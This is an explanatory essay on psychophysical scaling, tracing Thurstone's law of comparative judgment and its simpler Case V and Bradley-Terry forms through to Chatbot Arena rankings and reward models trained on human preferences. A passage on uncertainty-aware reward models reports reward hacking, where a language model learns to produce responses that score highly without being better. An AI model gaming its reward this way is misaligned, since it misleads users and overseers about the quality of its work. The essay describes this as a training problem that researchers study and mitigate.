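# What a century of psychophysical scaling teaches about collecting human judgments of AI outputs

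## How a choice between two items becomes a number

Psychophysical scaling is the branch of psychology that turns people's judgments into measurements. It began in the nineteenth century with weights, lights and sounds, where experimenters could check the judgments against a physical instrument. In the early twentieth century, psychologists extended it to qualities that no instrument measures, such as the excellence of handwriting or the seriousness of a crime. No instrument measures the quality of a chatbot's answers either, so AI developers often show people two answers and have them pick the better one. A statistical model then converts many such choices into scores, which public leaderboards use to rank AI systems. Developers also use the choices to train reward models, which assign a number to any AI response and are used in place of human judges during further training.

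The statistical models in common use simplify one that Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, published in 1927 in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Thurstone stated his model's assumptions openly and warned against using the simplest version without testing it. Over most of the century since, psychologists have studied where the model fails, and much of what they found bears on how to collect judgments of AI outputs.

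### What a 70% preference measures

Suppose a person reads two AI responses to the same question, A and B, and picks A. On another day, having forgotten that choice, the same person may well pick B. If the person picks A 70% of the time over many such occasions, how much better is A than B for that person?

Inconsistent choices make it possible to measure the gap between two responses. If A won every time, the choices would show that A ranks higher, but not by how much. A 70–30 split means that the gap is small enough for variation in the person's judgment to reverse the order fairly often. If the size of that variation is known, the size of the gap can be calculated from the split.

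Psychologists first made this idea into a rule without asking how large the wavering was. Gustav Fechner, the German founder of psychophysics, built his scale of sensation from "just noticeable differences" and took each of them to be an equal step. James McKeen Cattell and George Fullerton distrusted the observer's own sense of what was just noticeable and preferred to count errors. In Cattell and Fullerton's *The Psychophysics of Movement*, the measure of discrimination is the difference that an observer gets right 75% of the time; for weights of about 100 grams it averaged 6.2 grams over nine observers. The rule that "equally often noticed differences are equal" came to carry their names, for example in *Procedures in employment psychology*, which traces Edward Thorndike's scale of merit in handwriting to it. Under this rule, any two pairs that split 70–30 are the same distance apart.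 (Cattell himself is an odd person to credit with it. In *On Errors of Observation* Cattell rejected errors as a unit for the intensity of sensation, because many things can raise or lower the error while the sensation stays about the same.)

### Thurstone's law

Thurstone's contribution was to put the wavering into the model as a quantity of its own. The derivation has four steps.

Each time a person reads a response, they form a momentary impression of its quality. Thurstone called this impression the discriminal process, a deliberately neutral name, because it did not matter for his purposes whether the process was mental or physiological. The impression varies from one reading to the next, and its average position is the scale value of the item, meaning whatever people are judging.

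The standard deviation of an item's impressions is its dispersion (Thurstone's "discriminal dispersion"). An answer that is plainly good or plainly bad has a small dispersion because it makes nearly the same impression every time, while an ambiguous one has a large dispersion. Thurstone spaced the scale so that the impressions of any one item form a normal distribution, or bell curve. For a single observer, he regarded this as a definition of the scale, not an assumption about the mind. Data can still count against it, because the distance between two items has to be the same whichever third item they are both compared with.

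In the third step, the person compares the impressions that A and B make on a given occasion and picks the item with the higher one, with no option to call a tie. Over many occasions, the differences between the two impressions form a bell curve. Its centre is the difference between the two scale values, and its width depends on both dispersions.

Finally, the share of choices for A is the part of this curve that lies above zero. Reading the relation backwards, from the share to the distance, gives the law of comparative judgment:

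S1 − S2 = x12 √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2)

S1 and S2 are the scale values of the two items, and σ1 and σ2 are their dispersions. The symbol x12 is the normal deviate for the observed share of choices for item 1 over item 2, which is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, with that share of the area below it. It is 0 for a 50% share, 0.52 for 70%, 0.84 for 80% and 1.28 for 90%, and it is negative below 50%. The symbol r is the correlation between the two impressions within the same judgment. It is positive if, for example, a generous mood raises both impressions. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the impressions.

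A 70% preference puts A ahead of B by 0.52 standard deviations of the difference between the two impressions, but the percentage alone does not determine how large that standard deviation is. Suppose we measure the lead in units of A's dispersion. If the impressions are uncorrelated, A leads by 0.74 when B has the same dispersion and by 1.17 when B's dispersion is twice as large. If the dispersions are equal and the correlation is 0.5, A leads by only 0.52. The same 70% is therefore compatible with distances that differ by a factor of more than two.

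Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) used this point against the older rule. He imagined three specimens of handwriting, each one and a half times as ambiguous as the one before. He placed the second above the first by one dispersion of the first, and the third above the second by one dispersion of the second. Judges would prefer the better specimen 71% of the time in both neighbouring pairs, yet the distance from the second to the third is one and a half times the distance from the first to the second.

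The law contains no physical magnitude, so it applies to prose as well as to weights. For the same reason, as Thurstone pointed out in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, there is no correct choice, only a proportion of people or occasions that agree. Others had already extended judgments from physical qualities to non-physical ones with cruder methods. Hollingworth, in *Professor Cattell's Studies by the Method of Relative Position*, describes how Cattell went from having observers sort some 200 shades of grey by brightness to having ten leading scientists in each field sort their colleagues by merit. The scale's zero point and unit are both conventions. Thurstone, in *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, proposed the dispersion of one chosen item as the unit. A score of zero therefore does not mean that an answer is worthless, and a score of 2 does not mean that it is twice as good as an answer that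 scores 1.

### Five cases, from demanding to convenient

In its full form the law has too many unknowns. Every pair of items supplies one observed proportion, and if every pair also has its own correlation, the unknowns always outnumber the observations. Thurstone therefore described five cases, each of which (after the first) adds a simplification to the ones before it:

- Case I: one person judges every pair many times, and r is the same for all pairs. Five items are then the minimum, with ten proportions to determine nine unknowns.
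- Case II: a group of people replaces the single person, each judging every pair once, and the impressions that an item makes across the group also follow a bell curve.
- Case III: the impressions are uncorrelated (r = 0), while dispersions may still differ from item to item.
- Case IV: the dispersions differ only mildly, preferably by a tenth to a half of their size, which makes the equation linear and easier to solve.
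- Case V: all dispersions are equal. With that common dispersion as the unit, the law shrinks to S1 − S2 = 1.414 x12.

Case V is the version that survived into everyday use, although Thurstone had the lowest opinion of it. He thought Case IV would probably prove the most useful. He recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling", such as Thorndike's handwriting scale, and wanted an experimental test of the equal dispersions before anyone relied on them. His reason was that some kinds of items vary more than others in how hard they are to judge. In a weight-lifting experiment, the cylinders look alike and a careful experimenter keeps them at the same temperature, so they should be about equally hard to judge. English compositions differ in many ways at once, and some are harder to place than others. AI responses are much more like compositions than weights. If the dispersions of such items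 are unequal, a difference in ambiguity will appear in Case V scores as a difference in quality.

### Case V on three items

Suppose people compare three responses, A, B and C. They prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 65% of the time and A to C 80% of the time.

The first step is to look up the normal deviate for each proportion and multiply it by 1.414. This puts A 0.742 above B, B 0.545 above C, and A 1.190 above C. The first two distances sum to 1.287, slightly more than the 1.190 obtained by comparing A and C directly. Some discrepancy is expected because each proportion comes from a limited number of judgments.

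Averaging is a simple way to reconcile the distances. Each item's value is the mean of its distances from all three items, counting zero for its distance from itself. For A, this is (0 + 0.742 + 1.190)/3 = 0.644. The same calculation gives −0.066 for B and −0.578 for C. Since the zero point is arbitrary, we can shift all three values so that C is at 0, which gives scale values of 1.22 for A, 0.51 for B and 0 for C.

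The check runs the calculation in reverse, from the scale values to the proportions that they imply.

| Pair | Observed share | Normal deviate | Distance from this pair alone | Distance on the final scale | Share predicted back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 0.524 | 0.742 | 0.710 | 69.2% |
| B over C | 65% | 0.385 | 0.545 | 0.513 | 64.2% |
| A over C | 80% | 0.842 | 1.190 | 1.222 | 80.6% |

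All three predictions are within a percentage point of the data. Such checks were part of the idea from the start. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone recalled looking for a theory that could restore proportions after someone had erased them from the table. If the A–C proportion were erased here, the other two comparisons would predict 82% for it, close to the 80% observed.

The check would fail if A had beaten C only 60% of the time, with the other two proportions unchanged. The same averaging would then predict 62%, 57% and 68% instead of the observed 70%, 65% and 60%. With 400 judgments per pair, chance typically moves a proportion by two or three points, so misses of eight points would mean that no set of scale values on a single line fits these choices.

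A scale can pass this check and still get the distances between items wrong, as Thurstone's three handwriting specimens show. Their true proportions are 71% for each neighbouring pair and 84.5% for the two ends. Case V, fitted by the same procedure, predicts 70%, 70% and 85%, which almost anyone would accept as a good fit. But it places the middle specimen exactly halfway between the other two, when by construction it is 40% of the way up.

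A more direct test needs more items. In *Psychophysical Analysis*, Thurstone suggested taking two items as standards, comparing every other item with both, and plotting the two sets of normal deviates against each other. If the dispersions are equal, the points fall on a straight line with a slope of one.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most current work with AI outputs replaces the bell curve with a slightly different one. The Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952, gives the probability that people choose item i over item j as

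P = 1/(1 + e^−(si − sj))

where si and sj are the scale values (users of the model often call them strengths) and e is the base of natural logarithms. Equal scale values give 50%. The difference si − sj is the logarithm of the odds, so a 70% preference corresponds to a gap of ln(70/30), or 0.85.

This number is larger than the 0.74 of Case V only because the units differ. If the gap in standard deviations of the difference is multiplied by 1.7 before it goes into the logistic formula, the two curves almost coincide:

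| Gap, in standard deviations of the difference | Normal curve (Case V) | Logistic curve (Bradley-Terry) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 70.1% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 84.6% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 92.8% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The normal and logistic curves never differ by as much as one percentage point. On the three invented responses, both models place B about 42% of the way from C to A. The choice of curve matters mainly when one item is much stronger than the other. At a gap of three standard deviations, the weaker item wins about once in 740 comparisons under the normal curve and about once in 165 under the logistic curve. A few surprising votes for a much weaker item therefore change a Bradley-Terry fit, which uses the logistic curve, less than they change a fit based on the normal curve.

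Because the two models are close, Bradley-Terry also shares the weaknesses of Case V. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) treats them as members of one family. Every model in the family gives each item a fixed utility (its scale value) plus random noise, which is independent between items and follows the same distribution for all of them. Normal noise gives Thurstone's Case V, and noise with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, gives Bradley-Terry. Independent noise means r = 0, and a shared distribution includes equal dispersions, so switching from one curve to the other relaxes neither assumption.

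### Scoring responses and scoring models

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, called a score. To train it, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and have people pick the better response in each pair. They put the network's two scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the network so the formula gives a higher probability to the choice the person made. Over many pairs, this raises the scores of preferred responses relative to those of rejected ones.

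Here each item is a single response, which has two consequences not visible in the three-item example. First, people may judge a particular pair only once, which yields a single choice rather than a proportion such as 70%. The network has to infer the missing proportion from choices between other, similar responses, and nobody can check its prediction for that pair against an observed proportion. Second, the choices don't set a common zero point across prompts, because people compare responses to the same prompt and so provide information only about differences within it. Adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt would not change any predicted choice. People's choices therefore don't directly support scoring an answer to one question higher than an answer to another.

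Leaderboards use the same formula, but the items they compare are whole AI models. On Chatbot Arena, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it, a user types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for one before the site reveals their names. Each model is represented by a different response in every vote. The platform's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), announced a dataset of 100,000 such votes.

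*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes the calculation, which is a logistic regression. Each vote becomes a list of numbers, with 1 for one of the two models, −1 for the other and 0 for every model not in the comparison. The regression finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. The platform then rescales these strengths to resemble Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On the usual Elo convention, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a 70% preference corresponds to a lead of about 147 points. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about the scientific literature, uses the same regression and repeats it on 100 random resamples of the votes to estimate how much each rating could vary by chance.

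According to *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy page that Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) updated in April 2026, the site's published ranking code implements the Bradley-Terry model with an extension for features of the context. Arena uses the extension to adjust for the style of the answers, since strength alone does not account for the votes.

When the item is a model, its dispersion includes the reader's wavering, the variation among the model's own answers, the variety of questions users ask, and the differences between users. A 70% win rate can therefore arise in different ways. One model may write slightly better answers to everything, or it may win every coding question and lose every request for a poem on a site where 70% of the questions are about code and the rest ask for poems. Bradley-Terry assigns the same gap in both cases, but in the second the gap would vanish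 if users began to ask for poems half of the time, although neither model had changed.

Makur and Singh tested how well the simple version describes real votes from Chatbot Arena. They started with the five AI models that appeared most often in the data, then took the top seven, and so on up to 21. For each group, they repeatedly split the votes in half at random, estimated the strengths from one half, measured the misfit on the other, and compared it with a threshold from votes simulated under the simple version. With few AI models, the misfit exceeded the threshold in about 10% of the splits, for both the normal and the logistic curve. With 21, it did so in about 60%. The fit was statistically accurate for groups of about nine.

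This is evidence from human judges that one number per AI model adequately summarizes a small group, but it is doubtful that it does so for a long list. The result does not measure how wrong the long list is, because a test of this kind generally detects smaller departures as the number of items grows, and part of the increase may reflect that added sensitivity. The result also does not identify which assumption failed. For instance, Makur and Singh kept track of which answer came first on the screen, and neither curve can represent an advantage due to position.

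### What the simple version takes for granted

For a 70% preference to translate into one definite distance, as it does under Case V and Bradley-Terry, all of the following have to hold:

- Every item has the same dispersion, so people are as consistent about a vague or technical answer as about a plain one.
- The impressions of the two items in a pair are uncorrelated, even when one answer is a light edit of the other.
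- Quality has one dimension. An answer that is more accurate and an answer that is more pleasant to read differ only in their position on a single line.
- Context has no effect: an item makes the same average impression whatever people see before it or beside it.
- Judges are interchangeable, so a 70–30 split among a hundred people has the same meaning whether all hundred lean slightly towards A, or seventy firmly prefer A and thirty firmly prefer B.

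## Items that are judged less consistently than others

Thurstone used three handwriting specimens to show that unequal distances in quality can produce equal preference percentages when the specimens differ in dispersion, which is how much their perceived quality varies from one reading to the next. In a second example, he showed that equal distances can also produce unequal percentages. A percentage therefore stands for a fixed distance only if all dispersions are equal. In this example, specimens B and C have the same average excellence, and both are better than A. Judges find A and B easy to place and C hard. They might prefer B to A 90 or 95% of the time but C to A only 70 or 80% of the time, because C looks worse than A on a fair number of readings. When they compare B and C directly, the split is 50–50.

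The law of comparative judgment gives the size of the distortion. Suppose one item is one unit better than another. If both have a dispersion of 1, people prefer the better item 76% of the time. If one has a dispersion of 3 and the other stays at 1, the standard deviation of the difference grows from 1.41 to 3.16 and the preference falls to 62%. Case V converts 62% into a distance of about 0.45, less than half the true gap.

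The direction of the error depends on the opponent. The table below gives the win rates of two items with a scale value of 0 against opponents with a dispersion of 1.

| Opponent's scale value | Wins of an item with dispersion 1 | Wins of an item with dispersion 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 92% | 74% |
| −1 | 76% | 62% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 24% | 38% |
| 2 | 8% | 26% |

Ambiguity pulls an item's win rate against every opponent towards 50%. This lowers the item's estimated score if it mostly meets weaker opponents and raises it if it mostly meets stronger ones. If every item meets every other equally often, Case V places the ambiguous item closer to the middle of the list.

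### How a shared baseline can reverse the order

An evaluator may reduce the number of judgments needed by comparing all the items with one fixed reference and never with each other. If some items are judged less consistently than others, this design can put two items in the wrong order.

Suppose the reference S has a scale value of 2 and a dispersion of 0.5. Item A has a scale value of 0.5 and a dispersion of 0.5, while item C has a scale value of 0 and a dispersion of 3. A is better on average, and it beats C 57% of the time when people compare the two directly. Against S, however, C wins 26% of the time and A only 2%, because impressions of C vary much more widely. Ranking the two items by their wins against S therefore puts C first. Case V, applied to these two percentages, places C about 2.1 units above A and predicts that C would beat A 93% of the time, whereas the true figure is 43%.

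C's dispersion is six times A's here, but a much smaller difference would also cause a reversal. With the other values unchanged, C overtakes A once C's dispersion exceeds 0.8, which is 1.6 times A's.

The evaluator couldn't detect the problem from the baseline comparisons alone. Two percentages are just enough to place two items relative to S, so Case V reproduces them perfectly. Adding the direct comparison between A and C reveals the problem, because Case V predicts that A beats C 35% of the time instead of 57%. But even when fitted to all three pairs by averaging, Case V still places C above A.

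A reference of about the same quality as the items distorts the ranking much less. If S had a scale value of 0.5, A would beat it 50% of the time and C 43%, which is the right order. Adding a second reference well below both items also helps, because C's ambiguity makes it win less often against a weak reference. If that reference had a scale value of −2 and a dispersion of 0.5, A would beat it almost every time and C only 74% of the time.

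### Thurstone's experiment with nationalities

Thurstone looked for unequal dispersions in real judgments in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932). He thought the usual materials of psychophysics, such as weights and line lengths, were too uniform in ambiguity to show the effect, so he used attitudes towards 13 "nationalities", a word he applied to every group on his list, including some that weren't nationalities. He gave 250 pupils at a Chicago high school a printed list of all 78 pairs and asked them to underline the one in each pair they would rather associate with, guessing if necessary. Each pupil judged every pair once.

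He fitted Case V first. It gave Canadians a scale value of 0.97 and Spaniards −0.35, which predicts that 82.5% of the pupils would prefer Canadians to Spaniards; 79.9% did. The average error over all 78 pairs was 3.55 percentage points.

Case III requires an estimate of each item's dispersion, which Thurstone got from the pattern visible in the table above: the win rates of an ambiguous item change less from one opponent to the next. For each nationality he took the normal deviates of its 12 comparisons and calculated their standard deviation, V. Using the linear approximation of Case IV, he showed that V is roughly inversely proportional to 1 + σ, where σ is the item's dispersion measured in units of the average dispersion. This gives

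σ = a/V − 1

with the constant a chosen so that the dispersions average 1. In these data a was 0.985. For the English, V was 0.426, which works out to a dispersion of about 1.31.

Using the estimated dispersions reduced the average error by about 30%, from 0.0355 to 0.0249. Under Case V, the errors had been largest for Jews, averaging 0.058, and Thurstone found that the pupils' attitudes also varied far more towards Jews than towards any other group.

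Some improvement would be expected even if the true dispersions were all equal, because Case III has 12 more free parameters than Case V (13 dispersions, less one that sets the unit) and Thurstone fitted and checked both versions on the same 78 proportions. But with 250 pupils per pair, chance alone would produce an average error of roughly 0.015 to 0.025, depending on how lopsided the proportions are. Case V's error is well above that range, while Case III's is at the top of it, so Case V probably did fail to describe these choices.

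It is less certain that unequal dispersions were the reason. If pupils judged similar nationalities in similar ways, or used more than one standard, Case V would also miss, and the added dispersions could absorb some of the misses. Thurstone himself thought the errors of the individual dispersions were "undoubtedly large". (They also measure how much the pupils differed from each other, since nobody judged a pair twice.)

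Thurstone turned his earlier graphical test with two standards into a rule for choosing between the two cases. Case V is good enough if the plots for different pairs of items have slopes close to one; otherwise, Case III will fit better. In the nationality data, the slopes differed from one.

### Tests of fit, and what they miss

The graphical rule doesn't say how far from one a slope can be by chance. Frederick Mosteller (1951), in the third part of *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, supplied a significance test for Case V as a whole. It works as follows:

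- Fit Case V and calculate the proportion it predicts for each pair.
- Convert every observed and predicted proportion p into an angle, arcsin √p. With n judgments per pair, the sampling variance of this angle is about 821/n in squared degrees, whatever the true proportion.
- Square the difference between the two angles for each pair, add up the squares and divide the total by 821/n.
- Compare the result with a chi-square distribution with (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of items.

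Mosteller tried the test on the 1948 American League baseball season, treating the eight teams as items and the 22 games between each pair as judgments. The statistic was 14.78 with 21 degrees of freedom. If Case V held, chance would produce a larger value more than 80% of the time, so Case V fitted well.

The model usually fitted other baseball seasons too well, and Mosteller relayed a possible reason. Each total combines home and away games, and if a team wins 25% of its games in one place and 75% in the other, its total varies less than that of a team with an even chance in every game. The same could happen with judgments of AI responses. If people favour whichever response comes first and the evaluator shows each pair equally often in both orders, the pooled counts vary less than the formula assumes, which makes the test too lenient.

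The test also has little power on small samples. Mosteller calculated its power for three closely matched items with 48 judgments per pair. If one proportion is 12.5 percentage points away from the value that the other two imply, the test rejects Case V only 16% of the time, compared with 5% when Case V holds. By the same formula, the discrepancy would have to be about 24 points for the test to reject Case V half the time.

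Mosteller considered the chi-square test sensitive to judgments that don't fit on a single line, but it responds erratically to unequal dispersions. The second part of his series showed that when a single item has an aberrant dispersion, Case V misplaces only that item and spaces the others properly. If the aberrant item lies near the middle of the list, the test will probably miss it. This failure is fairly harmless for the ranking, because the error pulls the item toward the middle, where it already is. However, Case V will still predict overly lopsided results for that item against strong and weak opponents.

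Other failures are worse because they are harder to detect. Case V misplaces the middle of Thurstone's three handwriting specimens but still reproduces the proportions almost exactly. An experimenter would need roughly 2,500 judgments of each pair to have a 50% chance of detecting that misfit with Mosteller's test.

Makur and Singh applied their newer test to votes from Chatbot Arena and developed a more general theory of statistical power. When each of n items is compared with every other k times, the smallest misfit that any test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk). But a rejection by either test doesn't show that dispersions are unequal.

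A more specific approach, which requires more items, is to fit a model with unequal dispersions and see whether it predicts better. Thurstone calculated that solving Case III takes at least four items, which give six proportions for six unknowns. With only four, the model fits perfectly and can't be tested, so testing requires at least five, as Mosteller pointed out. He called the problem "hopeless" when every pair may also have its own correlation.

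Later methods estimated all the unknowns together instead of relying on Thurstone's approximation. Gulliksen (1958), in *Comparatal dispersion, a measure of accuracy of judgment*, treated the whole square root in the law as one quantity, the "comparatal dispersion", which measures the ambiguity of the comparison without dividing it between the two items. He estimated scale values together with the ratios of these quantities and applied the method to food preferences. From the late 1980s, psychometricians also used factor models, in which a few hidden dimensions account for the correlations between many items. These models keep the number of unknowns manageable, and statisticians have since applied them to AI leaderboards.

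### Variances and covariances on Chatbot Arena

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 1,374,996 human votes that Chatbot Arena had collected up to September 2024. The votes covered 129 AI models and 3,455 pairs of models, with an average of about 400 votes per pair.

They gave each AI model an average score and a random part, as Thurstone did, and built the variances and covariances of the random parts from two components. The first is a separate variance for each AI model. The second is a position for each AI model on three hidden factors. The variance of the difference between models i and j is then

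s = d_i + d_j + (squared distance between their positions on the factors)

where d_i and d_j are the separate variances. Two AI models that are close together on the factors tend to do well and badly on the same occasions, so the difference between them varies less. Ameli and colleagues divided each difference in average scores by √s before putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula. Without the factors, this amounts to a logistic version of Case III.

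Votes can't determine all of these quantities. The unit is arbitrary, as on any Thurstone scale. A more serious limit is that votes only provide information about the variance of each *difference*, and many combinations of individual variances and covariances produce the same variances of the differences. For example, the difference between two AI models has a variance of 1 if each has a dispersion of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, or if each has a dispersion of 0.71 and they are uncorrelated. Estimating an individual AI model's dispersion therefore requires an assumption about the correlations, such as that they are all zero.

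Ameli and colleagues compared 30 versions of the statistical model. Including variances and covariances changed the rankings more than any other feature, while treating ties more flexibly improved the fit most. But the rankings differed little, with any two versions ordering at least 98% of all pairs of AI models the same way (a Kendall's tau rank correlation of at least 0.96). The top places were stable, and most changes were further down the ranking.

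Ameli and colleagues also fitted each version to 90% of the data and predicted the remaining 10%, to see whether the extra parameters captured anything real. The table shows the root-mean-square error in the predicted number of wins per pair for the Bradley-Terry versions that count a tie as half a win.

| Version | Parameters | Error when fitted and checked on all data | Error on the 10% held back |
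|---|---|---|---|
| Equal dispersions | 129 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| A separate variance for each AI model | 258 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Separate variances and covariances | 645 | 17.4 | 27.1 |

The most flexible version cut the error by about 40% on the data used for fitting, a larger improvement than Thurstone saw in 1932, but the improvement almost disappeared on new data. A second measure of error, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, got slightly worse with each addition. When the versions ignored ties, the added parameters didn't improve either measure on new data.

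This is the best available evidence from human judges on unequal dispersions among whole AI models, and it suggests that these differences matter little for predicting votes. One plausible reason is that an AI model's dispersion pools thousands of answers to different questions from different people, which may leave most AI models with similar overall dispersions. The reordering due to covariance also shouldn't count as a correction of the simpler ranking, because when two versions predict new votes about equally well but disagree on the order of two AI models, the votes don't settle which AI model is better.

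None of this shows whether individual responses have similar dispersions. Each response is a single text, so pooling over answers and questions cannot even out differences between them.

### What it takes to estimate the dispersion of one response

Suppose a person compares response A with response B once and picks A. A may be slightly better and very clear, or much better and very ambiguous. It may even be worse. A single choice gives almost no information about the gap in quality and none about the dispersion of judgments for either response.

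A thousand judgments of the same pair give a precise share of choices for A, but that share determines only the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation of the difference. A 62% share fits both a gap of 0.45 between two plain responses and a gap of 1 between a plain response and a highly ambiguous one. More judgments of that pair will never distinguish the two cases.

Comparing a response with different opponents supplies the missing information. As the opponents get better, response A's win rate will fall slowly if A is ambiguous, as in the last column of the first table, and steeply if it is unambiguous. The opponents must be spread out in quality, and judges must also compare them with each other, since otherwise their own positions are unknown. By Thurstone's count, this requires at least four responses to the same prompt, with judgments of all six pairs, and a fifth response to check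 the result.

Repeated judgments are still necessary, because each share has to be accurate enough to show the slope. Against an opponent one unit weaker, the plain item in the table wins 76% of the time and the ambiguous one 62%. With 25 judgments, a share of 76% has a standard error of 8.5 points, so the two cases are hard to tell apart. With 100 judgments, it falls to 4.3 points.

That would be far too expensive for every response in a large training set. A reward model can avoid this expense only by generalizing. For example, it can learn that people judge long answers to vague questions inconsistently, and then assign a large dispersion to a new answer of that kind. Its estimate for any one response therefore depends on the assumption that responses with similar representations in the network also have similar dispersions.

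### Reward models that predict a variance

Several reward models from 2025 and 2026 output both a mean and a variance or standard deviation for each response, with mixed results.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained such a network on ordinary preference data. It predicts the share for a pair by averaging the Bradley-Terry formula over the normal distributions of the two rewards. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the network reached 84.2%, compared with 82.9% for a standard Bradley-Terry reward model. Averaging five standard reward models reached 84.8% but took five times the computation.

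Sun and colleagues saw the larger benefit when they used the reward model to train a language model. A common failure at this stage is reward hacking, in which the language model learns to write responses that score highly without being better. With the standard reward model, the language model's win rate peaked at about 600 training steps, then declined. When they subtracted a penalty for uncertain rewards, the win rate rose for longer and peaked higher.

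Sun and colleagues based the penalty on how much a response's reward distribution overlaps, on average, with those of other responses. They didn't use the predicted standard deviation directly because they found that a larger one doesn't necessarily mean more uncertainty. The uncertainty depends on how large the standard deviation is relative to the distance between the means. The average overlap tracked inconsistent labels. As they reversed more of the preferences in the training data, it rose until about half were reversed, then fell as the reversed preferences became the consistent ones.

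However, the predicted variance isn't quite Thurstone's dispersion. In training, it tends to shrink when the network predicts a choice correctly and grow when it predicts wrongly. The network can be wrong because people are inconsistent, which is dispersion, but also because it has seen too few similar responses. More training data would reduce only the second source of error. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty-aware reward models, deals with this second source, using upper and lower bounds to express uncertainty about the true reward.

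Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, report a less favourable result for the plain approach. They trained reward models on four datasets with several judgments per pair and found that a network that predicts a mean and a variance performed about as well as Bradley-Terry. When trained on HelpSteer3, one of the four datasets, the network had an accuracy of 78.7% on RewardBench, compared with 79.4% for Bradley-Terry. When trained on MultiPref, another of the four, it had 73.2%, compared with 71.7%. They add that a 2025 Berkeley thesis by Evan Frick also found the two comparable. The network's predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, which suggests that it hadn't learned to separate quality from ambiguity.

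According to Fang and colleagues, this is because preferences determine neither the zero point nor the unit of a scale. That isn't a problem on a single scale, but each prompt has its own scale, with a separate zero point and unit. Doubling all the means and standard deviations for one prompt changes none of the predicted choices, so the choices give no basis for saying that an answer to one question is more ambiguous than an answer to another.

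Their remedy is to add two coarse judgments of each response on its own: whether it exceeds a low threshold of quality, and whether it exceeds a high one. If z1 and z2 are the normal deviates for the probabilities of exceeding the low threshold t1 and the high threshold t2, then

standard deviation = (t2 − t1)/(z1 − z2)

mean = t1 + z1 × standard deviation

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. A response that exceeds the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that exceeds the lower one only 69% of the time, and the higher one still 50%, has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.

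With these extra labels, accuracy on RewardBench rose to 80–84% for HelpSteer3 and 78–82% for MultiPref. The gains were smaller on a second benchmark, PPE-P, where the MultiPref version with labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%. Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of several responses. Choosing by a low quantile of the reward distribution, which penalizes responses with a large predicted variance, improved the picks, as judged by another reward model rather than by people.

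The labels came from an existing reward model or LLM judges, and they carry information about quality as well as ambiguity. None of the baselines received them. Some or all of the improvement may therefore come from the extra supervision rather than from a better estimate of the variance. A Bradley-Terry model trained with the same labels would have helped separate the two explanations.

In *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, Lochab and Zhang (2025) trained a small network to turn a finished reward model's single score into a distribution. The average result on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness rose from 42.7% to 46.0%. The distributions were widest for ordinary chat and narrower for reasoning and difficult chat questions. But Lochab and Zhang fitted them to the original model's scores rather than to human judgments, after removing the roughly 25% of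 pairs in which those scores contradicted the human choice. The removed pairs probably included many of the ones people found hard to judge, so the widths are poor evidence of how much human impressions vary.

*Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026) applies Thurstone's model to image generators that produce a picture by removing noise step by step. Its reward model scores the unfinished pictures and gives each candidate its own variance, in addition to a variance shared by all candidates at the same noise level. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead models some judges as more consistent than others, whatever responses they are judging.

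There is still no direct human evidence that individual AI responses differ in dispersion. Sun and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, and Lochab and Zhang all used existing preference datasets, and none of them had people judge the same response many times against better and worse ones. Doing this for a few hundred responses would be enough to show how widely dispersions vary and whether they agree with the variances that reward models predict. People could also answer the two threshold questions themselves, with a few dozen judgments per response, which would give an estimate of dispersion that doesn't depend on which other responses are used for comparison.

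## Pairs that resemble each other

Cases III, IV and V all set the correlation r to zero. They assume that whatever makes one answer look better or worse than usual on a given reading does not affect how the other looks. Thurstone described two ways this could be wrong. A generous mood raises both impressions, which makes r positive. Contrast makes r negative, because an unusually fine handwriting specimen makes the one beside it look worse.

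Thurstone still set r to zero for complex items such as handwriting and children's drawings, because he expected contrast to be weak there. Contrast is strong for lifted weights and shades of grey, where nothing distracts the judge from the one difference, but handwriting specimens have many other visible attributes. He added that contrast is slight between items that lie close together, and scaling relies mostly on such pairs. He presented the idea that other attributes weaken contrast as a guess that still needed to be tested by experiment.

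Even if the guess is right, it removes only the negative cause. With contrast out of the way, nothing opposes the generous mood, and r should be above zero. This does no harm as long as r is the same for every pair. When both dispersions equal σ, the law becomes

S1 − S2 = x12 σ √(2(1 − r))

so a constant r changes the unit of the scale and leaves the relative distances alone. Case V needs equal correlations, which is a weaker requirement than zero correlations.

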